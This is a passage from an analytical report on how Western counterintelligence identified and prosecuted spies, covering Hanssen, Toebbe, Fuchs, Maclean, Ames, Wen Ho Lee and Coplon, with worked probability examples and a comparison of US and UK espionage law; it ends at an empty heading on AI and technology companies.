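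David Szady, who ran the investigation, defended it to CBS News, saying that the information kept pointing to the CIA and that the FBI could not examine every employee's finances. A costly home improvement or a breach of computer rules is weak evidence of spying on its own. But the FBI had no central place for collecting such reports, so nobody could put them together. In the spring of 1999 Hanssen found the investigation on the bureau's computer system, learned the suspect's name within a day and decided to warn the Russians.

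That August investigators confronted Kelley, and the CIA suspended him on full pay for about a year and a half. His lawyer said the investigators had told his relatives and colleagues that he was a Russian agent. About eight of the roughly 25 investigators believed he was telling the truth.

To settle the case, the FBI tried to buy evidence from Russian intelligence veterans. One had access to the file on the spy, which cost $7 million according to the historian Thomas Boghardt in an interview carried by LAist. The file did not name the spy, because Hanssen had never told the Russians who he was, but it included a recording of a 1986 phone call and came with a piece of a plastic rubbish bag. The team expected to hear Kelley on the recording, but someone recognised Hanssen's voice. According to Time's *The FBI Spy*, the FBI laboratory found two fingerprints on the bag and matched them to Hanssen's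 in the personnel files.

This file was convincing because the FBI could check it against its own fingerprint records and the memories of Hanssen's colleagues. The seller, who stood to make $7 million, had an obvious reason to lie but controlled neither source. In January 2001 the bureau gave Hanssen, who had first spied for the Soviet Union in 1979, a new job at headquarters so that it could watch him. On 12 February agents found $50,000 that the Russians had left for him, and on 18 February they arrested him after he left a package in return.

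Szady told CBS News that catching Hanssen proved the investigation had never stopped with Kelley. It did continue, but the decisive evidence against Hanssen came from a purchase meant to convict Kelley. The Washington Times (2011) reports that the FBI did not apologise to Kelley until five months after Hanssen's arrest, under pressure from Congress. Kelley returned to the CIA and worked there until 2006.

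### Jonathan Toebbe's offer

In April 2020 officials of a foreign government received a brown envelope from the United States containing US Navy documents, a memory card and a letter offering to sell more. The letter asked them to pass it to their country's military intelligence agency. The FBI's attaché in the country obtained the package in December 2020, according to an affidavit by the FBI agent Justin Van Tromp attached to the *Criminal Complaint* (Van Tromp, 2021). Van Tromp does not name the country, but The Maritime Executive's *Husband and Wife Each Get 20 Years for Selling Nuclear-Sub Secrets* identifies it as Brazil.

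A Navy specialist confirmed that the documents were genuine and contained secret nuclear information, so the FBI knew the sender was a real insider but not who he was. An undercover officer posing as a representative of the foreign government wrote to the sender, who called himself ALICE. This was a false-flag approach, like the visit to Kelley's door, although in that case the FBI had a named suspect but no proven offence.

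ALICE answered after six weeks. He refused to meet and worried that someone had intercepted his first letter. To test his contact, he asked for a signal at the country's building in Washington, which an impostor would struggle to arrange. Over a holiday weekend in May 2021, the FBI placed a signal at a location associated with the country, presumably with that government's help. ALICE saw it and agreed to go ahead.

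The FBI paid Jonathan Toebbe $10,000 in cryptocurrency and suggested a dead drop, a hiding place where one person leaves material for another to collect. On 26 June agents watched him leave a memory card at the site in West Virginia while his wife Diana appeared to keep lookout. Toebbe was a nuclear engineer for the Navy with a Top Secret clearance, and had worked at a naval reactor laboratory near Pittsburgh, which matched the return address on the envelope. After the FBI paid him another $20,000, he sent the password for the card, and the Navy found that it contained design details of the reactors in its Virginia-class submarines.

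The FBI delayed arresting him and arranged more drops in July and August, paying another $70,000. This gave it more evidence and a better idea of what he had taken. In a message left at the July drop, Toebbe listed more than 11,000 pages and sheets of documents, for which he wanted about $5 million. He remarked that the payments so far were exactly what an adversary would offer to trap him, but he kept going. The law limits what undercover officers may do to encourage a crime, but Toebbe had made his offer before the FBI knew of him. Agents arrested the couple on 9 October, after what the Justice Department (2021) describes as another drop in West Virginia.

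Earlier checks had not stopped him. The government renewed his clearance on 25 March 2020, a week before the envelope was postmarked. He wrote that he had collected the files slowly over several years in his normal work. He had also taken the Navy's training on the warning signs of insider threats, and boasted that "we made very sure not to display even a single one". He had a reason to exaggerate to his buyer, but his account fits what the monitoring experiments suggest about patient agents.

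The judge rejected the couple's first plea agreement, which would have given Jonathan about 12 years and Diana three. They pleaded guilty again in August 2022. According to the Justice Department's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and his wife sentenced for Espionage-Related Offenses*, he received 19 years and 4 months and she received 21 years and 10 months. West Virginia Public Broadcasting attributes her longer sentence partly to letters she wrote in jail urging him to take all the blame.

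The FBI learned of Toebbe only because the government he wrote to chose to pass on what he had sent. A hostile service that received the same envelope would have kept the documents and answered him itself. Cases like his are therefore poor evidence of how many insiders offer secrets to foreign states, since offers to the most dangerous buyers are the least likely to be reported.

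## Working from a clue to a name

Jonathan Toebbe revealed his identity by walking up to a hiding place that the FBI was watching. Most leads concern someone investigators cannot lure into view, so they have to work out who the person is. They build a candidate list of everyone who could be the agent, given the leads, and then try to shorten it.

### Building the list

Investigators usually begin by establishing exactly what leaked, then use distribution lists, sign-out sheets and staff records to find everyone who could have seen it. Next they compare those people's postings, travel and leave with the dates in the clue. Personal details, such as a relative abroad, can distinguish people whose access and movements look alike.

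The number of possible suspects depends heavily on how investigators define the leak. Perhaps a few dozen people could have given a foreign state a complete weapon design, but thousands may have been able to supply three measurements that appear in hundreds of documents. An early mistake about what was leaked affects the rest of the investigation.

Investigators can also combine clues from different sources. Meredith Gardner found a September 1944 message in the Venona telegrams that changed the cover name ANTENNA to LIBERAL, so he could apply what he knew about both names to one man. Another telegram gave the first name of LIBERAL's wife as Ethel. The FBI made the final identification of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1950. According to the NSA, the bureau made most of the American identifications by searching its files and investigating people.

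In November 1948 the FBI matched the cover names ROBERT, DORA and PILOT to Greg Silvermaster, his wife Helen and Lud Ullman, who lived with them. A match to three connected people is much less likely to be accidental than a match to one.

### Klaus Fuchs or Rudolf Peierls

The telegram that exposed Klaus Fuchs dated from June 1944. By 1949 the codebreakers could read enough of it to see that the agent REST had given the KGB part of a scientific report on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating uranium isotopes. The report's reference number belonged to a series by British scientists working in New York. The candidates were therefore those scientists and anyone who had received their papers.

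Robert Lamphere of the FBI obtained the report from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had inherited the Manhattan Project's files, and found that Fuchs was the author. This pointed to Fuchs, but a colleague could have passed on the same pages. The telegram also mentioned that REST expected to leave for Britain within weeks, which suggested that REST was a British visitor.

Fuchs's postings also matched REST's movements. NOVA's *The February 9, 1944 cable* reports that he arrived in the United States in late 1943, joined a team based at Columbia University in New York, and moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. REST met his courier in New York in February 1944 and lost touch with him that summer. In the autumn the courier called on REST's sister to find out where he had gone. Fuchs also had a sister, Kristel Heineman, in Massachusetts.

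Much of this also fitted Rudolf Peierls, another German-born physicist. He had brought Fuchs into the British bomb project, worked with him in New York and moved to Los Alamos in 1944, and he would have known the report. MI5 considered both men in the autumn of 1949. Peierls, who was innocent, had a Russian-born wife, so a profile based on foreign ties might have put him at the top of the list. But Fuchs had written the paper, and the telegrams about the sister fitted him.

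Once investigators had Fuchs's name, they could use evidence already in their files. After Igor Gouzenko's defection, Canadian police had found Fuchs's name in a suspect's address book, and a captured German record listed him as a communist. Neither had led anyone to him, because each contained many other names. Smithsonian magazine places his identification a few weeks after the Soviet bomb test of August 1949, slightly later than NSA does. He confessed in January 1950.

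Fuchs's confession helped the FBI find his courier, Harry Gold, who identified David Greenglass as another source at Los Alamos. Until then Theodore Hall had been a suspect, and his real name had appeared in a decrypted message. Smithsonian magazine reports that identifying Greenglass turned the investigation away from Hall, who never went to trial. Clues may come from several agents, so finding someone who fits some of them does not clear everybody else.

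### Donald Maclean's journeys to New York

By early 1949 the codebreakers knew that an agent codenamed HOMER had leaked secret telegrams between Churchill and Roosevelt to the KGB, and that the leak came from the British embassy in Washington. Many people there could have seen the telegrams. The first inquiries concentrated on junior staff, apparently because officials found it hard to imagine a senior diplomat as a spy.

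In the spring of 1951 the codebreakers recovered more of a telegram from June 1944 and learned that HOMER had been travelling from Washington to New York, where his pregnant wife was staying with her mother. Donald Maclean, a diplomat at the embassy in 1944, had made such journeys to see his American wife, Melinda. Dozens of people had access to the telegrams, but hardly any can have had a pregnant wife in New York that month.

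MI5 had taken two years to identify Maclean, who by then was head of the Foreign Office's American department in London. The British government did not want to reveal the decrypts in court, so MI5 needed other evidence or a confession. Its watchers followed him in London but not to his home in the country. Kim Philby, who knew about the inquiry through his post in Washington, arranged a warning through Guy Burgess. Maclean and Burgess fled on 25 May 1951, a few weeks after MI5 identified Maclean and a few days before it planned to question him.

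### Striking people off, or weighting them

The quickest way to shorten a list is to strike off everyone who fails to match a clue. The danger is that clues can be wrong. A source may misremember a date, or a codebreaker may misread a place name. Suppose there are three clues and each is 90% reliable, meaning that the true agent matches it nine times out of ten. If the errors are independent, the chance that the agent is still on the list after all three is:

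0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

In 27% of such investigations, the agent is no longer on the list. With five clues of the same quality, this rises to 41%, and with ten, to 65%.

If a wrong clue leads investigators to strike the real agent off their list, they may not notice the mistake. Suppose the list starts with one agent and 99 innocent people. Each clue has a 10% chance of being wrong about the agent, and each innocent person has a 20% chance of matching it by coincidence. If investigators keep only the people who match all three of their clues, they will often be left with a single name, which looks like success, but that person will be innocent 23% of the time.

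Investigators can instead keep everyone on the list and adjust how strongly they suspect each person. They ask how likely a clue would be if the person were the agent, and how likely if not. In this example, a match is 4.5 times as likely for the agent as for an innocent person (90% against 20%), so it multiplies a candidate's odds of being the agent by 4.5. A mismatch is eight times as likely for an innocent person as for the agent (80% against 10%), so it divides those odds by eight.

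| Clues matched | Effect on a candidate's odds | Chance that the agent is in this group | Innocent people expected in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | multiplied by 91 | 72.9% | 0.8 |
| 2 | multiplied by 2.5 | 24.3% | 9.5 |
| 1 | divided by 14 | 2.7% | 38 |
| 0 | divided by 512 | 0.1% | 51 |

About 11 people match at least two clues, and the agent is among them 97% of the time. Suppose one person matches all three clues, ten match two, 38 match one and 51 match none. The person who matches all three has a 76% chance of being the agent, and each of the ten has about 2%. If solid evidence later clears the leading candidate, the chance for each of the ten rises to 9%, so the investigators know where to look next. A team that had ruled out everyone else would have nobody left, and might be reluctant to believe the evidence.

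The same method works for two people. Suppose investigators began with even odds between Fuchs and Peierls. They might judge that a spy was three times as likely to hand over his own paper as a colleague's, and that the telegrams about the sister were five times as likely if REST was Fuchs as if he was Peierls. The odds would become 15 to 1 in favour of Fuchs, a probability of about 94%. These figures are invented, and in a real case they would be guesses too, which is the main weakness of weighting. Weighting also keeps more innocent people under suspicion for longer, and a wider inquiry is harder to keep secret.

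Striking people off the list is reasonable when the evidence is almost certain. If payroll records show that someone joined the programme a year after the leak, there is little point in keeping them on it. Investigators go wrong when they treat a polygraph result or a colleague's recollection as equally strong evidence.

### Why it took nine years to find Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames offered his services to the KGB in April 1985, and the FBI arrested him in February 1994. For most of the time in between, the CIA had no proper candidate list, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994).

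In June 1985 Ames gave the KGB documents identifying more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources on Soviet activities. The CIA soon noticed that it was losing sources, but it could attribute some of the losses to Edward Lee Howard, a dismissed employee who had also been talking to the KGB and who fled in September 1985. By mid-1988 the CIA had counted 16 betrayed recruited sources. Howard had certainly known about three and might have known about seven more, but he could not have known about the other six.

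The CIA considered several explanations that did not involve another spy. The KGB might have been reading the CIA's communications or have got into the US embassy in Moscow, or each operation might have failed for its own reasons. The KGB encouraged this uncertainty. In June 1988 one of its officers told the CIA that poor technique had exposed five sources whom Ames had in fact betrayed.

In October 1986 the CIA set up a four-person task force to look for what the lost cases had in common. The team asked which employees had known about those cases, but it did not draw up a formal list of suspects or investigate anyone who seemed likely. It also did not fully study the operations that had survived. Comparing them with the lost cases might have helped, because an officer who knew about all the lost sources and none of the surviving ones is a more likely suspect than an officer who knew about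 both.

The inquiry also kept changing direction. In 1987 the task force spent months investigating whether a Marine guard had let the KGB into the Moscow embassy. The only investigator working on the losses was also looking for a possible spy in another CIA office. By October 1988 he had checked 90 employees there and had ten suspects, but reported "so many problem personalities" that nobody stood out. He also spent about a year on an officer whose unexplained money turned out to come from a spouse's inheritance.

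In November 1989 a colleague reported that Ames, who had seemed short of money before a posting to Rome, was now living beyond his means. The colleague knew that the family of Ames's wife, Rosario, was not rich. An investigator discovered that Ames had bought a house for $540,000 with no mortgage on record, and by January 1990 he also knew of three large currency transactions. The investigator then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over the inquiry. When he came back, his superiors gave him other leads.

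He returned to Ames's finances that autumn, and in December asked for a background check and a polygraph. Several colleagues told the background investigators about Ames's spending, but the polygraph examiners did not see those interviews. In April 1991 Ames's responses indicated deception about contacts with foreigners. Four days later a different examiner retested and passed him. In July a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, from very limited information, that Rosario's family was prosperous. The passed polygraph and the Bogotá report were weak evidence of innocence, yet the investigators put the financial inquiry on hold that autumn. Ames had meanwhile worked in the CIA's Counterintelligence Center, where he had access to data on American double agents.

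The search improved in the summer of 1991, when the CIA and the FBI formed a joint team to look for individuals. It found 198 CIA employees who had had access to the lost cases and chose 29 for priority attention. Its members admitted that this choice was more art than science, and some CIA members relied on "just some kind of vibes" about colleagues. The team kept the other 169 on its list, asked the CIA's security office to review their files, and planned to interview people from the whole list. Ames was high on several members' own lists, though some of them suspected others more.

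Sandra Grimes, a CIA officer on the team, compiled a detailed chronology of Ames's activities, including his lunches with Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat he was supposedly assessing as a possible source. The FBI eventually identified more than 14 meetings between May 1985 and July 1986. Chuvakhin was in fact bringing him money from the KGB, usually $20,000 to $50,000 in cash, which Ames split into deposits of less than $10,000 to avoid bank reporting rules.

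In 1992 the team compared Ames's bank records with the chronology and found that he had made deposits after his lunches with Chuvakhin. For example, he met Chuvakhin on 17 May 1985 and deposited $9,000 the next day.

A simplified example shows why such a pattern matters. Suppose an officer has 14 lunches in 420 days and makes three cash deposits, each on the day of a lunch or the day after. Those days make up 28 of the 420, or one in 15. If the deposits had nothing to do with the lunches, the chance of all three falling on those days would be one in 3,375. Even if the team checked 198 people with similar records, the chance of finding at least one match by luck would be about 6%. The calculation assumes that deposits are equally likely on any day, so it would overstate the evidence if lunches and deposits both tended to follow payday.

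Ames's early deposits and several of his lunches had been on record since 1985. The CIA could have compared them years earlier if it had listed the people with access and looked into their finances. The FBI took over the case in 1993. The committee accused the CIA of "gross negligence" and recommended 23 changes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Blasts CIA Over Ames Case* (1994).

### Wen Ho Lee and the 1995 document

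In 1995, the CIA received a Chinese document containing details of American nuclear warheads, including the W-88, which is carried on submarine missiles. The CIA later judged that the document had been planted, but some of the information was classified and accurate, so the Department of Energy wanted to know how China had obtained it.

A panel of weapons experts found that China had acquired a limited amount of classified information. The Department of Energy then began an inquiry that ended with a single suspect, Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos. In 1999 the attorney general asked the federal prosecutor Randy Bellows to lead a review of the case. His team's *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry* shows how the list of candidates shrank.

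The department's inquiry misrepresented the experts' findings and exaggerated the leak to the FBI. This narrowed the search before it began, because many more people and places had held the limited information than the inquiry assumed.

Over eight months, one investigator from the department and an FBI agent on loan together made four trips and held three interviews. They avoided talking to most of the weapons scientists for fear of alerting a spy, although the experts on the panel already knew about the leak. At Los Alamos they found 70 employees who had travelled to China, then narrowed the list to those who also had access to the W-88. They never examined Sandia, the laboratory that had engineered the design into a weapon, or the Pantex weapons plant. They dropped the Livermore laboratory because a scientist there misunderstood a question about dates.

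In March 1996 the FBI agent wrote a plan for further work at six sites, including Livermore, Sandia and Pantex. The department removed the plan from the version of the report it sent to the FBI, along with a caution that the team still had to check records elsewhere. It also dropped another suspect without explanation. The report called Lee and his wife, Sylvia, "the most logical suspects". Two days later the FBI opened an investigation of the couple and nobody else. A senior agent who read the report much later called it "a piece of junk" and thought there could easily be 300 suspects.

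Bellows's team agreed that Lee deserved a full investigation. He had access to the information, had met Chinese nuclear scientists on two trips to China, and had come to the FBI's attention in the early 1980s through his contact with the subject of another espionage case. But several people mentioned him to the inquiry largely because of that contact, so their mentions added little independent evidence.

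Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said that investigators had singled Lee out because he was Chinese American. A plan from June 1995 did propose starting with American citizens of Chinese heritage, but the review found no evidence that anyone had carried out that proposal. It concluded that racial bias did not explain the choice of Lee, and noted that investigators had selected files by access, travel to China and contact with Chinese visitors. This fairly answers the charge that they looked only at Chinese Americans, but it leaves doubts about the method, because people with family or professional ties to China are more likely to travel there, whether or not they are spies.

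While the FBI concentrated on Lee, it failed to notice what he was doing on his computer. The Attorney General's Review Team's *Introduction, Executive Summary, Mission Statement, Methodology, and Acknowledgments* explains that the FBI could have searched his computer files at any time from 1996 to 1998 but wrongly believed it could not. The FBI also wanted him to keep his access so he would not suspect anything. He could enter a vault of 50,000 classified documents and use computers that held some of the most important American weapons secrets, and nobody was watching him. In 1997 he copied a large amount of this material to a tape. That August the FBI's director told the Department of Energy not to leave Lee's access in place for the sake of the investigation, but the department did not act until December 1998.

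The FBI searched Lee's office with his consent in March 1999, which eventually led to his indictment that December. A grand jury charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets under the Atomic Energy Act and the Espionage Act (Los Angeles Times, 2000). None of the counts accused him of giving anything to China. He spent nine months in solitary confinement before the government's case collapsed and he pleaded guilty to one count of downloading sensitive material, according to Fox News' *Justice Department Releases Report on Wen Ho Lee Probe*. The judge apologised to him for how the government had held him.

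The downloads were a serious breach of security, but they did not explain the 1995 document. The FBI did not begin a wider search for the source of the W-88 information until 1999. Bellows's team concluded that the FBI could have started it in 1996.

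## Turning a suspicion into proof

Investigators may identify the right person but fail to secure a conviction because their source is too secret to reveal or a court refuses to hear it. Venona raised both problems. Hatch explains that the Army shared the Venona decrypts on condition that the FBI never made them public or used them as evidence. The FBI could use them only as "starter kits" for investigations that would produce separate evidence.

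Alan Belmont, a senior FBI official, argued against using decrypted KGB telegrams in court in a 1956 memo quoted in The Nation's *Cables Coming in From the Cold*. He wanted to keep Moscow from learning how far the Americans had broken its codes, but his main reasons were legal. The decrypts might not meet American standards of evidence, and even if they did, their deficiencies might limit their value. The rule against hearsay, for example, generally excludes statements by people whom the defence cannot question, and the KGB officers who wrote the telegrams would not testify. Codebreakers would also have had to defend every gap and every identification of a cover name in front of a jury.

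### Klaus Fuchs confesses

According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, the service began intercepting Fuchs's letters and telephone calls in July 1949 but found nothing incriminating. Fuchs later said that he had last handed over information in February or March of that year, so MI5 had probably started too late.

MI5 decided to press Fuchs for a confession and chose William Skardon, a former police Special Branch officer, to do it. On 12 October Fuchs told Henry Arnold, the security officer at the Harwell atomic research centre, that Leipzig University in East Germany had offered his father a professorship. History Room's *Klaus Fuchs* reports that Arnold then arranged several interviews with Skardon. A father in a communist country was a real security concern, so Skardon could ask about Fuchs's private life without revealing what MI5 suspected.

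In December 1949 Skardon told Fuchs that MI5 knew about his spying. Fuchs denied it, but confessed a month later. On 27 January 1950 he dictated a statement to Skardon and initialled every page. In the extract in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he describes giving away the principle of the plutonium bomb as the worst thing he had done. He was also reluctant to expose the intermediaries who had carried his information, so at first the confession did more to help the case against him than to expose his network.

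The National Archives' *Emil Julius Klaus FUCHS*, the catalogue entry for his prosecution file, states that Fuchs's conviction rested solely on his confession and that the investigation itself produced no evidence of espionage. He pleaded guilty, and his trial on 1 March lasted less than two hours, according to History Today's *Atom Spy Klaus Fuchs Jailed*. The plea saved the prosecution from explaining in open court why MI5 had suspected him. The judge sentenced him to 14 years, the maximum.

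Skardon had little to bargain with, because English courts excluded confessions that officials had obtained by threats or promises, and MI5 would have had no case if Fuchs had kept denying everything. Coldspur's *Liverpool University* describes this as a wider problem in which the British authorities had clear evidence of Soviet spies but believed they could not prosecute them without a confession.

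### Theodore Hall stays silent

The lead to Hall was in one way better than the lead to Fuchs. A decrypted telegram gave Hall's real name, whereas investigators had to work out that the codename REST referred to Fuchs. But Hall never confessed to the FBI. When agents questioned him and his friend Saville Sax in Chicago in March 1951, both denied spying. Hall had left Los Alamos several years earlier, so the agents had little prospect of catching him with secret papers. Letters quoted by The Nation show that the FBI also wrote to the Air Force about Hall's brother Edward, an Air Force major.

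The Department of Energy says a lack of corroborating evidence prevented his prosecution. The Moscow Times' *US Files Reveal Extent of Soviet Infiltration* reports that he moved to Britain in 1962. He admitted what he had done only after the government published the decrypts in the 1990s, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*.

Hall was one of scores of spies who were never prosecuted, according to the Washington Examiner. Its article *Outed From the Cold* lists only about a dozen people, including the Rosenbergs, against whom the authorities found enough independent evidence to bring charges. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan told The Moscow Times that the country would have been better off with everything in the open. He had a point, since Kim Philby had already told Moscow about the codebreaking programme. However, Moscow may not have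 known which messages the Americans could read, and a trial would have revealed that. Openness would not have solved the hearsay problem either, so Hall might well have escaped conviction anyway.

### Judith Coplon goes free

According to NSA, the FBI told the codebreakers in early 1949 that the agent with the cover name SIMA was Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst. She was still spying, so the FBI could gather fresh evidence.

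*United States v. Coplon* (Hand, 1950), the ruling on one of Coplon's appeals, describes what the investigation found. Coplon had been reading FBI reports on Soviet agents as part of her job. When her superior, William Foley, took this work away from her, she asked her successor for the reports anyway. In January and February she travelled to New York and met Valentin Gubitchev, a Russian employee of the United Nations. FBI agents watched both meetings but saw no papers change hands.

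On the morning of 4 March, Foley gave Judith Coplon a decoy memo about a Soviet trading company and told her it was "hot and interesting". She took the train to New York that afternoon, and she and Gubitchev spent the evening wandering around Manhattan, separating and meeting again. Agents arrested them at 9:35 p.m., before any handover. Her purse contained 22 summaries of FBI reports, notes on the decoy in her handwriting, and a typed explanation of why she had failed to get a top-secret report.

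Juries in Washington and New York convicted Coplon. In December 1950 the appeal court in New York reversed the second verdict, even though Judge Learned Hand wrote that "the guilt is plain". The agents had arrested her without a warrant, which the law then allowed only if a suspect was likely to escape before they could get one. Hand thought she would have gone back to her job, her only source of papers. The FBI had also had all day to get a warrant. It had raised the number of agents following her from seven to 24 and arranged for a matron to take charge of her at the courthouse. The arrest was therefore unlawful, and the prosecution could not use the papers from her purse.

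The FBI had also tapped her telephones, with the attorney general's approval. Federal courts did not admit evidence from wiretaps or anything they led to, so the prosecution had to prove that its evidence came from elsewhere. The trial judge read some of the wiretap records in private and found that the taps had not led to any of the evidence. Hand thought he was probably right, but ruled that the prosecution could not prove this with records that the defence was not allowed to see.

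The FBI said that a "confidential informant" had first alerted it to Coplon. Her lawyers suspected that the informant was another wiretap, but the judge stopped them from finding out. The source was presumably the Venona decrypts, which the prosecution had never tried to use. If so, the FBI could not answer the lawyers' questions without endangering the secret, and this damaged the prosecution.

The appeal court in Washington took a different view of the arrest. In *Coplon v. United States*, Miller (1951) reasoned that any private person could arrest someone committing a serious crime in front of him, so an FBI agent could too. The court upheld the conviction on the trial record but ordered a hearing into whether the FBI had listened to Coplon's calls with her lawyer. If it had, she was entitled to a new trial, however strong the evidence. According to Time's *What the FBI Heard*, an FBI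 agent had already admitted that the bureau listened.

The government never retried her. A lawyer told the Supreme Court in 1968 that prosecutors had dropped the case rather than disclose the surveillance. The FBI could have avoided some of the trouble by getting an arrest warrant that morning and not listening to her calls with her lawyer. Congress dealt with the arrest problem within a month of Hand's ruling by giving agents wider powers to arrest without a warrant.

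### Watching a suspect or stopping him

Watching a suspect can reveal his handler and produce evidence that does not depend on a secret source. But he may pass on more secrets in the meantime, or discover the investigation and flee, as Donald Maclean did. Arthur Adams, a Soviet spy who targeted the Manhattan Project, escaped to the Soviet Union even though the FBI was following him closely.

The choice depends largely on whether the suspect is still active. Suppose that each week of watching has a 10% chance of producing evidence fit for court and a 3% chance that the suspect finds out and flees, and that otherwise nothing happens. The chance that the evidence comes first is:

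10 / (10 + 3) = 77%

If the suspect has stopped spying, the weekly chance of new evidence might be 1%. The evidence then comes first only 25% of the time, and the average wait for either outcome rises from about eight weeks to 25. Watching was therefore a much better choice in Coplon's case than in Fuchs's.

Investigators also have to decide whether to leave the suspect's access in place. Removing it limits the damage but may warn him. Leaving it makes sense only if somebody is watching him. Nobody was watching Wen Ho Lee when he copied weapons secrets at Los Alamos. Changing the suspect's duties is a useful compromise if there is a believable reason for it. Foley's restriction kept some reports from Coplon, and her efforts to get around it became evidence against her.

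The case of Harry Dexter White, a Treasury official, led to a public argument about this choice. The FBI sent the White House a report on him in December 1945, but he still became an executive director of the International Monetary Fund the following May. Harry Truman, president at the time, later said he had let the appointment go ahead to avoid exposing the FBI's inquiry. J. Edgar Hoover, the bureau's director, denied agreeing to this. In testimony reproduced in Time's *The White Case Record*, Attorney General Herbert Brownell argued that if there was solid evidence of espionage, being unable to convict White was no reason to promote him or even keep him. Brownell was right that the standard for holding a sensitive job should be higher than the standard for staying out of prison. But his argument assumes solid evidence, and investigators often have to decide about access before they have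 it.

### Searching and confronting

A covert search can turn up documents or messages before the suspect knows of the investigation. In October 1993 FBI agents secretly searched Aldrich Ames's house and found evidence on his computer. They had the attorney general's approval but no court warrant. Ames pleaded guilty, so no court ruled on whether the search was lawful. If the case had gone to trial, his lawyers could have tried to exclude what the agents found, as Coplon's lawyers did with the contents of her purse. A search can also alert a suspect who notices that something has moved.

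Confrontation is more useful when the spying is over and there is little left to find. But it works by surprise, so investigators get only one good chance. A guilty suspect who says nothing now knows that he is under suspicion, and can destroy papers or leave the country. Fuchs remained free for a month after Skardon accused him. For an innocent person, such as Brian Kelley, a confrontation can start a long ordeal. Investigators should therefore secure the records and decide how they will respond to a denial before they speak to the suspect.

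### Prosecution or dismissal

A prosecution can punish a spy and deter others, and it gives the government something to bargain with. Robert Hanssen avoided a possible death sentence by pleading guilty and agreeing to tell investigators what he had betrayed. Without a deal, the government may have to reveal secrets at trial and may still lose the case.

Some prosecutors settle for a lesser charge. William Weisband, who betrayed the codebreakers' work on Soviet systems, spent a year in prison for contempt of court after ignoring a summons to a grand jury. The government never charged him with espionage, which would have meant discussing that work in public.

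An employer can dismiss or move someone on much less evidence than a jury would need. As with the suspects at Berkeley, the Army drafted Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at the Chicago laboratory, and nobody ever indicted him for espionage. Removing someone this way is quick and keeps sources secret, but the person can still pass on what he knows, as the CIA discovered with Edward Lee Howard. In 1950 the British authorities were easing Bruno Pontecorvo, one of Fuchs's colleagues, out of Harwell and into a professorship at Liverpool when he fled to the Soviet Union.

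The low standard of proof also makes it easier to ruin an innocent person's career. A company that suspects a foreign state is behind a theft has another reason not to rush to dismiss someone, because that could end a government investigation it doesn't know about. It should talk to the authorities first, unless the secrets are in immediate danger.

### Warrants and secret evidence in the United States

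Since Coplon's time, Congress has passed laws on both secret surveillance and secret evidence. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government can ask a special court for permission to monitor a suspected spy, but it must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An American generally counts as an agent if they knowingly gather intelligence in secret for a foreign power in a way that involves, or may involve, a crime. Congress extended the system to physical searches in 1994, after the Ames case.

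Investigators need more than a person's place on a list of possible suspects. In 1997, Justice Department lawyers declined to take the FBI's application to the court in the Wen Ho Lee case because they thought the evidence was too weak.

Prosecutors can use the results of the surveillance at trial if they notify the defence. If the attorney general certifies that disclosure would harm national security, the judge reviews the application in private to decide whether the surveillance was lawful. This protects sources, but defence lawyers can hardly challenge mistakes in a document they have not read. In 2019, for example, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign.

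The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 deals with secrets that might come out at a trial. Previously, defendants could put pressure on the government by threatening to reveal them, a tactic known as graymail. Now the defence has to say before the trial which secrets it expects to disclose, and the judge holds a closed hearing on whether they are relevant and admissible. The government can then propose replacing a secret with a summary, which might say "a foreign official" instead of naming a source, or with an admission of the relevant facts. The judge has to accept the substitute if it gives the defendant substantially the same ability to make a defence. If it doesn't, and the government still refuses to disclose the secret, the judge can dismiss the charges.

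These rules might have helped with Coplon's "confidential informant", because prosecutors could have offered a statement about the lead without mentioning codebreaking. They would have done little in Hall's case, because the act does not let prosecutors convict people on secret evidence, so they would still have needed evidence they could show a jury.

### Britain's National Security Act

Britain prosecuted Fuchs under the Official Secrets Act 1911. The National Security Act 2023 replaced that Act for espionage, and its main offences took effect that December.

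| | Official Secrets Act 1911 | National Security Act 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Anything that might be useful to an enemy | Anything restricted, or that one would expect to be restricted, to protect the UK's safety or interests |
| Link to another state | The state must be an "enemy" | The person acts for a foreign power or intends to benefit one |
| Maximum sentence for espionage | 14 years | Life |
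| Passing trade secrets to a foreign power | No separate offence | Up to 14 years |
| Assisting a foreign intelligence service | No separate offence | Up to 14 years |

The case against Christopher Cash, a parliamentary researcher, and Christopher Berry, a teacher, failed over the word "enemy". Prosecutors charged them in 2024 with passing information to China between 2021 and 2023, before the new law took effect. Both denied it. The courts had ruled in another case that an enemy could be any state that was a threat to national security at the time. Prosecutors dropped the charges in September 2025, saying that the government would not provide evidence that China had met this test. Critics thought a jury could have decided the question itself. Under the new act, prosecutors would not have needed to prove that China was an enemy.

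The new act also covers people who ought reasonably to have known that their purpose was harmful to the UK, even if they did not. This makes it easier to prosecute someone who avoided asking where his information was going, but increases the risk of convicting someone who was merely foolish. The old law was harsher in one respect, because it allowed a jury to infer a harmful purpose partly from the defendant's "known character".

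The act did not solve the problem of secret sources. British criminal courts still generally exclude intercepted calls and messages, so tapping the phone of a spy like Fuchs today would normally provide leads but not evidence. Prosecutors can ask a judge to let them withhold sensitive material from the defence, but they must drop the case if withholding it would make the trial unfair.

An undercover operation avoids the difficulty by producing witnesses who can testify. In 2025 a jury at Winchester Crown Court convicted Howard Phillips of the new offence of assisting a foreign intelligence service. He had offered personal details of Grant Shapps, then the defence secretary, to two undercover officers he took for Russian agents. The judge sentenced him to seven years in prison. The FBI had used a similar approach to catch Jonathan Toebbe. Unlike Toebbe, Phillips had no access to a secret programme,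 but the offence does not require the information to be secret.

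## What the cases at AI and technology companies show

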